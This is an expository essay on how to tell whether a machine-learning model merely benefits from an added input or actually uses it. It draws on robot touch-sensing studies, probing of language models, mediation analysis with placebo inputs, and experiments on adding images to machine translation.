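# Whether a model benefits from information and whether it uses it

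## What it means to benefit from an input and to use it

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label, a question into an answer, or a camera image into the movement of a robot's arm. Engineers often try to improve a model by adding an input, such as a second sensor, a message from another model or a record of earlier attempts. A higher score does not show that the model relies on the new input. An added input can raise a model's score even though the model behaves almost the same when someone replaces that input with a meaningless one. The *benefit* of an input and its *use* are therefore separate quantities that require separate experiments to measure.

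Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which have many adjustable values called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to improve the network's outputs on a set of examples. A policy is the learned rule that an agent (a robot, a game player, a program that operates software) uses to turn what it observes into actions. Some policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Others learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts and receives a numerical score called reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word.

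### A robot that gains from touch

*TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared several robot policies on simulated tasks, including lifting a can. Every policy learned from the same 50 demonstrations per task. A policy called π0.5, which uses camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, lifted the can in 25% of attempts. SimpleTouch, which adds readings from touch sensors in the gripper, lifted it in 65%. On that evidence, touch raises the success rate by 40 percentage points. Li and colleagues then replaced SimpleTouch's touch readings with a fixed frame showing no contact, without retraining the policy. It still lifted the can in 55% of attempts. A policy of their own design fell from 88% to 0% under the same change.

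Their explanation is that cameras and motor commands already predict most of what a touch sensor reports. When a gripper closes on an object, the soft gel on the sensor deforms in a mostly predictable way. This explains why the blank frame lowered performance only slightly, but not where the other thirty points came from.

Fan and Guo (2026), in *PredTac*, ran a similar test by swapping in touch readings from another attempt at the task. In their simulations, a separate network estimates the touch readings from camera images and the robot's position. On a valve-turning task, the policy with this input succeeded in 44.7% of attempts, against 31.0% for a policy that learned from vision alone. In another batch of trials, the swap lowered the trained policy's success only from 44.0% to 40.3%. On a task called Barbed-spike, the advantage over vision was smaller, at 8.7 points, and the swap lowered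 success more, by 9.0 points. The swap removed only part of the touch information, because Fan and Guo left the reading that describes the goal intact. The two batches also followed different protocols, so their figures can't be subtracted from each other. Still, the swap lowered success less on the valve task, where touch input had helped more.

### Two definitions

The benefit of an input is the difference in performance between a system that had the input and a comparable system that did not. Let x be the ordinary inputs and z the extra one, and let f be a model trained on both and g a model trained on x alone. The benefit of z is the score of f(x, z) minus the score of g(x). The model f uses z if its behaviour changes when z changes while x and all the parameters of f stay fixed. Because this second definition does not involve g, measuring the benefit of z cannot establish whether f uses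 it.

Benefit is measured by comparison, so its size depends on the baseline. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports 59% for π0.5 and 68% for SimpleTouch on lifting a can, again with 50 demonstrations. Touch therefore added 40 points in one set of experiments and 9 in the other, almost entirely because the policy without touch did so much better in the second. The thirty unexplained points may be partly due to a weak baseline.

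The benefit of an input also depends on what other inputs the model has. In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot, and touch added 17.5 points on one benchmark and 1.2 on another. The paper suggests that the difference may be due to the second benchmark's richer camera views. The measured benefit also depends on the choice of score. In *GIFT* (2026), a robot hand gripped a cup successfully in 25 of 25 attempts both with and without force readings, so counting only successes would show no benefit, but the median grip force was about 1.2 newtons with the readings and 2.55 without.

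Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can also end in different behaviour. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting values of the parameters. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025) describes eight sensor configurations for a spacecraft-inspection agent, each trained with ten seeds. The agents without extra sensors learned visibly different flight paths with different seeds. Fan and Guo trained their vision-only policy and their predicted-touch policy with one seed each, so some of the gap between the two could be due to chance.

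An input often has several parts, and a model's benefit from the whole does not show that it uses each part. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) describes language models that see their own earlier attempts at a task, each with the reward it earned. The models do better with this record than without it, but the improvement stays largely the same when the experimenters flip, randomise or delete the reward values, so most of it does not depend on those values.

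A model uses an input when the input changes its output, even if its score stays the same. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper on clinical prediction, proves that the best possible predictor never does worse with an extra input, because it can ignore that input. Its accuracy rises only if the input changes the decision in some cases. Suppose a laboratory value moves a model's confidence in a diagnosis from 70% to 90%. The model has used the value, but if no such shift crosses the decision threshold, its accuracy stays the same.

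### All four combinations occur

A model can both benefit from an input and use it. In *FELT* (2026), a robot with touch inserted a tube in 11 of 20 attempts, and a vision-only robot did so in 8. When zeros replaced its touch readings, the robot with touch succeeded in 4.

A model can also neither benefit from an input nor use it. *CoRA-VTLA* (2026) reports 68% success for a robot whose memory included past commands and motions and 73.33% for one whose memory left them out. In a separate prediction test, shuffling the commands did not change the error.

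The clearest cases of benefit without use are policies that benefit from an input during training but don't receive it afterward. Yang and colleagues trained a policy that never receives touch to match the outputs and internal states of SimpleTouch, which does. It averaged 77.5% over four simulated tasks, compared with 61.5% for an ordinary vision-only policy and 79.5% for SimpleTouch. This policy doesn't need to be tested for use of touch, because it has no touch input to change. *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) reports success with a simpler method. Hiding the touch readings at random half of the time during training doubled a match-lighting robot's success rate to 40% when it then worked from vision alone.

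A model can also use an input without benefiting from it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that sees the dashboard, learns to brake only when the brake light is already on, and so drives worse than a policy with the dashboard masked. The light and the braking coincide in the demonstrations, so this shortcut produces almost no training error, but it fails on the road, where the policy itself has to start braking. In experiments, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of policies for several standard control tasks and video games. These policies needed many more demonstrations to match policies without the added input, or never matched them. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the expert's moves better on unseen recordings but earned less reward when it played.

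This does not contradict the theorem about the best possible predictor, because training is finite and real models fall short of the optimum. In reinforcement learning, *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) similarly argues that a large enough policy could learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, but that a limited training budget can leave it giving too much weight to inputs that merely happen to vary with the state of the task.

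### Carrying information

Use is easy to confuse with a third notion, the presence of information in a network's internal state. This state consists of the layers of intermediate numbers through which the network computes its output, and it can contain enough information to recover an input or some property of it. The standard test for presence is probing, in which researchers train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the property from the internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later step of the computation depends on it. It also does not show benefit, because it does not compare the network with a system that lacked the input.

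*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) showed that the presence of information in a model's internal state is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. The study tested BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Its procedure trains a probe to read a property from the internal state, deletes the direction the probe relied on, and repeats this until no simple probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. The reduced state then goes to the layer that predicts words. Probes could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet deleting this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Probes read detailed part-of-speech categories about as well, with 89.5% accuracy, but deleting those reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting an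 equal number of random directions reduced it only to 56.5%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much deletion harmed word prediction. The deletion took place late in the network, so BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, deliberately using only sentence pairs in the past tense so that tense could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered tense from the models' internal states with roughly 80% accuracy, about the same as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with. When the models started with random ones instead, accuracy on tense fell to a little over 60%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.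 Similarly, in reinforcement learning, the modules in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) developed readable internal structure even when they did not improve the agent's performance.

### The tests, and what could explain a benefit without use

Most of the evidence comes from three basic tests. Retraining measures benefit by comparing the original model with a new one trained without the input. Removal and replacement change the input to a trained model, which provides evidence about whether the model uses it. Removal sets the input to zero, an average or some other blank value, as Li and colleagues did with the no-contact frame. Replacement swaps in the input's value from another example, as Fan and Guo did with the borrowed readings.

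When retraining shows a benefit but the other tests show little use, there are several possible explanations. One is that adding the input also made the network larger. A touch sensor needs its own branch of the network, which adds parameters and computation and so raises the network's capacity, the range of rules it can represent. *TacGen* (2026) tests this explanation on a simulated picking task, where success was 24.6% without touch and 97.9% with it. A vision-only network eight times as wide, trained with twice as many passes through the data, reached 27.9%, so capacity explains less than a twentieth of the gap.

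Another candidate is regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting quirks of its training examples, so that it does better on new cases. Noise can have this effect. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) notes that adding Gaussian noise inside a network during training is equivalent to penalising large parameters. An input might therefore help just because it varies. A placebo input, which has the same shape as the real one but no information about the case at hand, can test this. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) reports such a test on robot policies that receive force readings, in which new policies were trained and tested with pure noise in place of the readings. Success at inserting a plug did not change significantly, which is consistent with regularisation but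 also with the force input never having helped. On inserting a key, one policy's success rate fell from 42.5% to 15.0%, so the force information itself mattered for that task.

An input may also matter only while a model is learning. In *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024), robots in ten simulated tasks had extra sensors during training only. This closed 79% of the performance gap between agents that never had the sensors and agents that kept them. In one task, a robot has to find and pick up a block without sight. A blind learner rarely comes across the block, so it has few successes to learn from. A second policy that can see finds the block easily and fills the training data with useful attempts. The blind policy learns to search by touch, moving in a spiral.

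A new input's format may also help, whatever the content, by lengthening the prompt, giving the model more text to write or adding a training step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) separates some of these effects for a language-model agent that received an additional training signal, a text to predict. The agent scored 49.5% without the signal, 69.3% with the true texts, 76.0% with the texts shuffled among examples, 73.4% with random words and 61.5% with random tokens that lacked the usual format. The format therefore accounted for part of the gain, and the experiment detected no benefit from the true content.

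The remaining possibility is that the model does use the input but the test is too weak to detect it. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) found in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that BERT-based models store sentence structure redundantly, so that either half of the internal state holds nearly as much of it as the whole. An experimenter who alters one copy may see no effect because the model uses the other. With probes designed to cover all the copies, Tucker and colleagues found that models used sentence structure even where the earlier method had detected no use. The test of SimpleTouch with the can could also be too weak. Blanking the touch frame leaves the cameras in place, which may supply the same information, and a change in the robot's grip affects the success rate only if it decides whether the lift succeeds.

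## Dividing a gain into parts

Several of these explanations can hold at once. A touch sensor may enlarge a robot's network, help its policy learn, and supply readings that the trained policy uses. A single figure for the benefit combines all three effects. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics common in medicine and the social sciences, offers a way to separate them by dividing the effect of a treatment among the routes by which the treatment acts.

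### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; dating from 2001) discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so the drug acts both directly and through aspirin, the mediator. The total effect is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients. Pearl separates the two routes using hypothetical cases. The *natural direct effect* is the change in recovery if patients take the drug but each takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if patients go without the drug but take as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take.

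Let Y(a, m) be the average outcome with treatment a and mediator value m, where a is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Let M(a) be the mediator value that follows from treatment a. Then:

- total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
- natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

In linear models the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. In general they don't, because the drug and the aspirin may act differently together than apart. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. For this patient the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the patient recovers with the treatment. The recovery is due to an *interaction*, the effect of two changes together beyond the sum of their separate effects.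 Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the effect of the mediator on patients who take the drug.

Epidemiologists also divide the effect more finely, into four parts, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas. The controlled direct effect is the treatment's effect while the mediator stays at a chosen reference value. The pure indirect effect is the effect of the change in the mediator by itself. The mediated interaction is the extra effect that appears when the treatment is present and has also changed the mediator. The reference interaction is the amount by which the treatment's effect changes when the mediator moves from the reference value to the value it takes without treatment. It is zero if the two values are the same.

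### Training input and test input

For a machine-learning model, the treatment is the input it receives in training, and the mediator is the input it receives at test time. The two normally match because engineers test a model with the same kinds of input it trained on. An experimenter can separate them with a placebo input such as noise.

Let Y(a, b) now be the mean performance of models that train with input a and receive input b at test time, where 1 is the real input and 0 the placebo. Let Y(none) be the mean performance of models built without the input. The benefit then divides into three parts:

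Y(1,1) − Y(none) = [Y(0,0) − Y(none)] + [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The equation holds for any numbers, because Y(0,0) and Y(1,0) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first bracket is the *placebo gain*, the improvement that remains when a placebo replaces the real input in both training and testing. The second is the *training part*, which comes from training with the real input and remains when a placebo replaces it at test time. The third is the *use part*, which disappears when the trained model receives a placebo. In Pearl's terms, the training part is the natural direct effect, and the use part is the effect of the mediator on the treated. The placebo gain corresponds to the effect of giving patients a sugar pill instead of nothing.

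Suppose that models without the input score 60 and that the other scores are as follows:

| | Placebo at test time | Real input at test time |
|---|---|---|
| **Placebo in training** | Y(0,0) = 66 | Y(0,1) = 66 |
| **Real input in training** | Y(1,0) = 69 | Y(1,1) = 70 |

The benefit is 70 − 60 = 10 points. The placebo gain is 6, the training part 3 and the use part 1, so only one of the ten points depends on the value the trained model receives.

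Experimenters often run only some of these conditions. *Subject-Invariant Cross-Modal Decoding of Perceived Speech from Brain Recordings* (2026) tests a model that takes sensor locations as an input by retraining it with the locations shuffled, which is a version of Y(0,0). Machine-translation researchers have similarly retrained models with noise in place of images. Comparing such a model with the original gives only the sum of the training part and the use part. *DIVINE* (2026) reports a version of Y(1,0) for a system that assesses neurological disorders of the face and mouth. The trained system's accuracy was 98.3% with sound and video, 89.3% without video and 84.3% without sound. These drops estimate the use part, but not how much either input contributed during training. Researchers have used a related approach to divide the gain from a zoom tool for vision-language models more fully.

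### How noise can improve a model

Noise can improve even simple statistical models, so a placebo gain of six points isn't implausible, even though noise contains no information about the case at hand. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, studied bagging, a method that trains many decision trees on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. They simulated 100 observations with five informative variables, then added up to 250 columns of random numbers. When the outcome was almost entirely random, the error on new data kept falling as they added columns. With about 25 columns, bagging overtook the best-tuned random forest (a refinement of bagging) trained on the original variables. When the outcome was somewhat more predictable, adding about 50 columns helped, but adding more made the predictions worse.

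The noise columns compete with the informative ones. Individual trees rely on each informative variable less often, so its weight in the average shrinks, and the model fits the quirks of its training data less closely. For linear regression, Mentch and Zhou cite an exact result. Let X be the table of real variables, N a table of q noise columns that each have variance λ/q, and y the outcomes. Of all the coefficients that reproduce the training data exactly, take the set with the smallest sum of squares. The coefficients on the real variables are then

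Xᵀ(XXᵀ + NNᵀ)⁻¹y

As q grows, the random products in NNᵀ average out, and the matrix approaches λ times the identity matrix. The formula becomes that of ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients, with λ as the strength of the penalty. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) calls the deliberate use of this effect "noisy feature regularisation". Adding noise variables can do slightly better than ridge regression. In one simulation in *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023), forecasts from 200 informative predictors had a mean squared error of 2.85 with added noise variables, compared with 2.93 for ridge regression without them.

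In a neural network, the placebo gain also includes any contribution from the extra parameters, the longer prompt or the additional computation. It can exceed the benefit of the real input. The agent in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, for example, scored higher after learning to predict shuffled texts than after learning to predict the true ones. Some statistical tests count an input as important whenever a model does worse without it. Placebo gains make these tests unreliable, because pure noise can pass them.

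### Why the use part is normally an interaction

The interaction in the two-by-two table is the effect of the real input at test time on a model that trained with it, minus its effect on a model that trained with the placebo:

[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = (70 − 69) − (66 − 66) = 1

This is the mediated interaction in the four-way division. The reference interaction is zero because the placebo is both the reference value and the value paired with placebo training.

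Here the interaction accounts for the whole use part. This is the normal result, because a model has to learn how an input relates to the right answers before the input can help. A model trained with noise in place of that input could not learn this, so real values help it no more than noise does. Similarly, neither the drug nor the aspirin did anything alone for Pearl's patient.

In some cases, the interaction is larger or smaller than the use part. A model that trained with noise may respond arbitrarily to the real values, because they may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. If they lowered Y(0,1) from 66 to 62, the interaction would rise to 5, although the use part would still be 1. But a language model may understand an input in plain English without any training on that input. Y(0,1) would then exceed Y(0,0), and the interaction would be smaller than the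 use part.

### When the loss exceeds the benefit

The use part can also be larger than the whole benefit. Suppose that Y(none) and Y(0,0) are both 60, Y(1,0) is 40 and Y(1,1) is 70. The input brings a benefit of 10 points, but replacing it costs the trained model 30:

70 − 60 = 0 + (−20) + 30

Such numbers could arise if the input is a hint that gives the right answer in 70% of cases and the model has learned to follow it every time. If the experimenter swaps the hints between cases, they might be right only 40% of the time, and the model's score would fall to 40. A model that never had hints works from the ordinary inputs and scores 60. The model with swapped hints scores lower because it follows them even when they are wrong.

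The loss under replacement measures how strongly the model depends on the input, including the harm that a false value can do. It is therefore not a share of the benefit, and it would make no sense to divide 30 by 10 and conclude that use explains 300% of the gain. The negative training part can also mislead. Training with hints may have improved how the model handles its ordinary inputs, but if the model always follows the hint, that improvement never appears in its answers.

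### Why experimenters can run every condition

In most studies of people, researchers cannot observe the mixed conditions. To measure the natural direct effect of Pearl's drug, they would have to give each treated patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken untreated. Finding that amount means testing the same people with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, point out that randomly assigning both the treatment and the mediator does not solve the problem. Such a trial sets the mediator to values the experimenter chooses, but the definition requires the value each person would have had untreated.

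Robins and colleagues propose dividing the treatment instead. In their example, smoking can cause heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Ordinary smokers receive both nicotine and the other toxins in cigarettes, and people who quit receive neither. Suppose that nicotine affects the heart only through blood pressure and that the other toxins don't affect blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking without having to control participants' blood pressure. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes this approach, which it calls "separable effects", and distinguishes these effects from Pearl's natural effects. The two kinds of effect coincide in the cigarette example only because of the assumptions about nicotine and the other toxins.

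The treatment is easy to divide for a machine-learning model because the experimenter controls the training and test inputs separately. A saved model can process the same test cases twice, once with real inputs and once with placebos, without the first round affecting the second. The full design requires training models in only three ways: without the input, with the placebo and with the real input.

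The parts are harder to separate for agents, because their actions affect what they observe next. A touch sensor's readings depend on how the robot has gripped the object, so two policies that both receive real readings may soon receive different ones. A difference between Y(0,1) and Y(1,1) then reflects both the readings each policy produced and what it learned to do with them.

### Choices that change the answer

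The formula above changes the training input first and the test input second. An experimenter could also change the test input first, going from Y(0,0) to Y(0,1) and then to Y(1,1). With the numbers in the table, the test input then accounts for 0 points and training for 4, instead of 1 and 3. With the hints, if Y(0,1) is 60, the test input accounts for 0 points and training for 10, instead of 30 and −20. Robins and colleagues give both orders for treatments in general. Both are valid, and they differ only in where they count the interaction. Changing the training input first suits a study of use, because the last step then compares one trained model with itself. An experimenter can avoid the choice by reporting the interaction separately.

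The result also depends on the placebo. Suppose the experimenter replaces the hints with blanks, and the model works from its ordinary inputs and scores 60. The use part is then 10 and the training part 0. Swapped hints measure the damage from false information, while blanks measure the loss from missing information. A blank can be off-distribution unless training included blanks, as it did for the match-lighting robot, whose touch readings disappeared half of the time. The placebo gain also varies with the choice of placebo. In Mentch and Zhou's simulations, independent noise made predictions worse once the outcome was fairly predictable, but noise that partly copied one of the real variables could still improve them. The placebo should also be the same in Y(0,0) and Y(1,0), or the training part will include the difference between two placebos.

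Chance differences between training runs can hide small parts of a gain. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports a set of tests in which leaving out one or both of two training techniques lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.1 points, while the standard deviations of the results ran from 3.8 to 5.5 points. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the experimenter trains n models of each kind, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is 4 × √(2/n) points. With five seeds it is about 2.5 points, too large to detect a training part of 3 points reliably. Reducing it to 1 point takes 32 seeds for each kind of model. The use part is usually easier to measure, because Y(1,1) and Y(1,0) come from the same trained models and much of the variation between seeds cancels out.

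Finally, a performance measure can miss a change in behaviour. For example, a robot might get the same reward for passing an obstacle on the left or the right. If it goes left 90% of the time with the real input and 20% of the time with a placebo, the use part is zero, although the input largely determines its route. Comparing the actions directly would reveal the change. One measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7, on a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap.

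### Mediation inside a trained network

Researchers already apply mediation analysis to neural networks, but mostly to find which components of a trained network carry the effect of an input to the output. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used it to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early text-generating language model. In one example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The mediator was a component such as a neuron, which is a single number in the network's internal state. To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value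 for "nurse". Because they could run every version of the same sentence, they too avoided the problem of testing a patient twice.

They found strong interactions between neurons. In the small version of GPT-2, the effects of changing neurons separately added up to 4.0, whereas changing them all together had an effect of 112.3. Attention heads, which pass information between words, acted more independently. The sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of their joint effect.

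*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research that followed. The mediator may be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction in the internal state that spans many neurons. The indirect effect is how much some output measure changes from a normal run when the experimenter gives the mediator another value. That value may be zero, the mediator's value on a different input, or its average over many inputs.

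These analyses hold the trained parameters fixed and cover only the row of the two-by-two table for models trained with the real input. They can trace how such a model processes the input, but they cannot measure the placebo gain or the training part, because each requires another training run. If an input helped a model learn and then became unnecessary, the analyses would find no effect passing through any component and would not explain the benefit.

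Vig and colleagues did compare a trained model with an untrained one. For sentences about occupations, the total effect in small GPT-2 was 112.3 after training and 0.12 with random parameters. Training therefore produced the bias, but the comparison does not show which part of the training data was responsible. *What Changed?* (2022) repeated the analysis on versions of GPT-2 with different further training, some of it intended to reduce gender bias. The strongest effects of single neurons stayed in the first two layers, but the most influential attention heads were in different layers in different models. This makes it harder to measure a training part for a component, because an attention head in one model may have no counterpart in a separately trained model, even though an experimenter can give both models the same placebo.

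## Images added to machine translation

In machine translation, researchers measured the benefit of adding images, tested rival explanations for it, and built a model that shows how much of the image input reaches its output. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and concerns small models trained from scratch. Current vision-language models, which take images and text, behave somewhat differently.

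Adding images to machine translation was a reasonable idea because a photograph can show what an ambiguous word means. In "She put the glasses on the table", for example, "glasses" could mean spectacles or drinking glasses, and German has a different word for each. Most experiments used Multi30K, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with English captions and their translations. Systems that received both the photograph and the caption often scored better than text-only systems, and their designers usually attributed the improvement to the photograph.

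The usual score is BLEU, which compares a system's output with a human translation. Let pₙ be the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the human version. Then

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^¼

where B is 1 unless the output is too short, in which case it is smaller. A correct translation in different words loses points, and one wrong noun in a long text costs very little. METEOR, another common score, also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms.

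### Unrelated pictures and missing words

*Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* (Elliott, 2018) tested three trained English–German systems with photographs that belonged to other captions. One system scored 57.3 METEOR with either the right or the wrong photographs. With the wrong ones, the second system's score fell from 57.0 to 56.8 and the third's from 55.0 to 53.3. The third system depended most on the photographs and had the lowest score even with the right ones.

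Elliott also compared the probabilities that the systems assigned to the correct translation. The swap affected these probabilities for the first system but not the second, so the first system used the picture even though its METEOR score stayed the same. Elliott counts two of the three systems as sensitive to the picture in the text of the paper but only one in the published abstract, perhaps because only the third system was sensitive on both measures.

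Some of the loss may occur because the wrong picture introduces errors. When the third system received a caption about a man wearing Mardi Gras beads with an unrelated photograph, it added a Hawaiian shirt to the translation.

Translating the captions rarely required the pictures. The people who wrote the German translations never saw the pictures, and Elliott cites a later check in which only 13% of the German test translations needed an edit to reflect them.

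Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) tested this explanation in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation* by removing words from the captions in both training and testing. When translating full English captions into French, their text-only system scored 70.6 METEOR and their three systems with pictures scored 70.7 to 70.9, a difference that was not significant. When they hid the main nouns, about a quarter of all words, pictures raised the score by as much as 4.2 points. Giving the best system the wrong pictures then lowered its score by 9.7 points, to 5.5 below the text-only system.

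In another experiment they showed only the first few words of each caption. They also trained "blinded" models, which received wrong pictures in both training and testing as a placebo input. Their results are enough to divide the benefit into its three parts, so the table gives this breakdown for one of their designs, in METEOR points.

| Words shown | Benefit | Placebo gain | Training part | Use part |
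|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 3.7 | −0.2 | −2.5 | 6.4 |
| First 6 | 2.6 | −0.3 | −2.6 | 5.5 |
| First 12 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| First 20 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| All | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.7 |

The use part shrinks as the caption becomes more complete. The training part is negative because a model that learned from matching pictures also follows wrong ones, as in the earlier hints example. With full captions, scores had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 points across runs, so the small values in the last rows could be due to chance.

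Wrong pictures produced no clear placebo gain in this experiment. The models already used strong dropout, a form of regularisation that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step (here 40% or 50%, depending on the layer). This may have left little for a meaningless input to add.

### A gate that closes

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, designed a translator that shows how much of the picture gets through. It is a small Transformer, the standard type of network for language. An encoder first turns the caption into a table of numbers, H_text, with one row per word. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network trained beforehand, turns the photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a learned matrix converts these into a vector v as long as one row of H_text. The model then computes a gate Λ, which holds a value between 0 and 1 for every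 entry of H_text, and uses it to mix in the picture:

Λ = sigmoid(Wv + U H_text)

H = H_text + Λ ⊙ v

Here W and U are learned matrices, the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication, with v repeated for each word. The result, H, goes to a decoder that writes the translation. If the gate is 0, the decoder receives only the text.

On the standard 2016 English–German test set, the gated model scored 41.96 BLEU and the text-only model scored 41.02. The 0.94-point difference would usually be attributed to the images.

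The gate values contradict this. They averaged slightly above 0.5 at the start, fell to about 0.48 after the first pass through the training data, and then fell towards zero. In the finished model they averaged 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ on the same test set, and no gate value on any Multi30K test set exceeded 10⁻¹⁰. When a computer adds a contribution this small to a number of ordinary size, rounding normally removes it. Wu and colleagues didn't swap pictures in the finished model, but swapping pictures within the test set should change nothing, so the use part is effectively zero.

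This reading of the gate depends on the size of v. Wu and colleagues point out that in an older design the picture's vector was far smaller than the text's, so even a fully open gate would have let almost nothing through. In their own model, v would have to be enormous to offset a gate of 10⁻²¹.

### Noise and weight decay in place of pictures

To find out where the gain came from, Wu and colleagues retrained three designs with random Gaussian noise in place of the picture features. They compared each design with the text-only model on three German and three French test sets, for 18 comparisons in total. The models with noise outperformed the text-only model in 13 of them, and the models with real pictures did so in 14. When the two were compared directly, the models with real pictures did better 10 times and the models with noise 8 times.

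The next table gives the BLEU scores for the gated design. Because the finished model does not use its picture, the whole difference in scores between real pictures and noise comes from training.

| Test set | Text only | Noise | Real pictures | Placebo gain | Training part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German 2016 | 41.02 | 41.53 | 41.96 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| German 2017 | 33.36 | 33.52 | 33.59 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
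| German MSCOCO | 29.88 | 29.87 | 29.04 | −0.01 | −0.83 |
| French 2016 | 61.80 | 61.58 | 61.69 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| French 2017 | 53.46 | 54.21 | 54.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| French MSCOCO | 44.52 | 44.88 | 44.86 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| **Average** | **44.01** | **44.27** | **44.33** | **0.26** | **0.07** |

The average benefit is only about a third of a point, and noise accounts for most of it.

Noise can help because the training set is small. Multi30K has 29,000 training captions, which are short and repetitive, and a network with millions of parameters can fit their accidental details. This overfitting shows in the text-only results, where a model with 49.1 million parameters scored 38.33 on the 2016 German test and one with 2.6 million scored 41.02. Noise changes the values the decoder receives, so training favours rules that don't depend on their exact size. The noise can act only while the gate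 is open, so any such help must come early in training.

Weight decay has a similar effect without any extra input. It shrinks each parameter slightly towards zero at every training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it. Wu and colleagues found that a text-only model with well-tuned weight decay matched or beat the models with pictures on the German tests. The overall size of the gated model's parameters was 97.7% of the text-only model's after training with pictures, and 95.2% after training with noise.

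The same pattern appeared in other data. On VaTex, a set of English video captions with Chinese translations, the text-only model scored 35.82 BLEU. The gated design scored 36.06 with video and 36.01 with noise, while the text-only model with weight decay scored 36.32. Another experiment used sentences that had no pictures. A second design, which looks up related photographs for each sentence, raised the score from 28.62 to 29.03, and weight decay alone raised it to 29.14.

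### How far the evidence goes

The closed gate is much stronger evidence than the BLEU scores. Wu and colleagues averaged three runs per setting and did not report how much the runs differed. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of a difference between two such averages is about 0.4 points, as large as many of the differences in the table. Winning at least 13 of 18 independent comparisons would happen by chance about one time in twenty, and these comparisons are not independent because several use the same text-only model. The gain also depends on the metric, since the gated model had slightly lower METEOR scores than the text-only model on all three German test sets.

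The experiments show that simpler methods can produce a gain of the same size as pictures do. They don't prove that noise and pictures are equally good, because a half-point contribution from training could go undetected.

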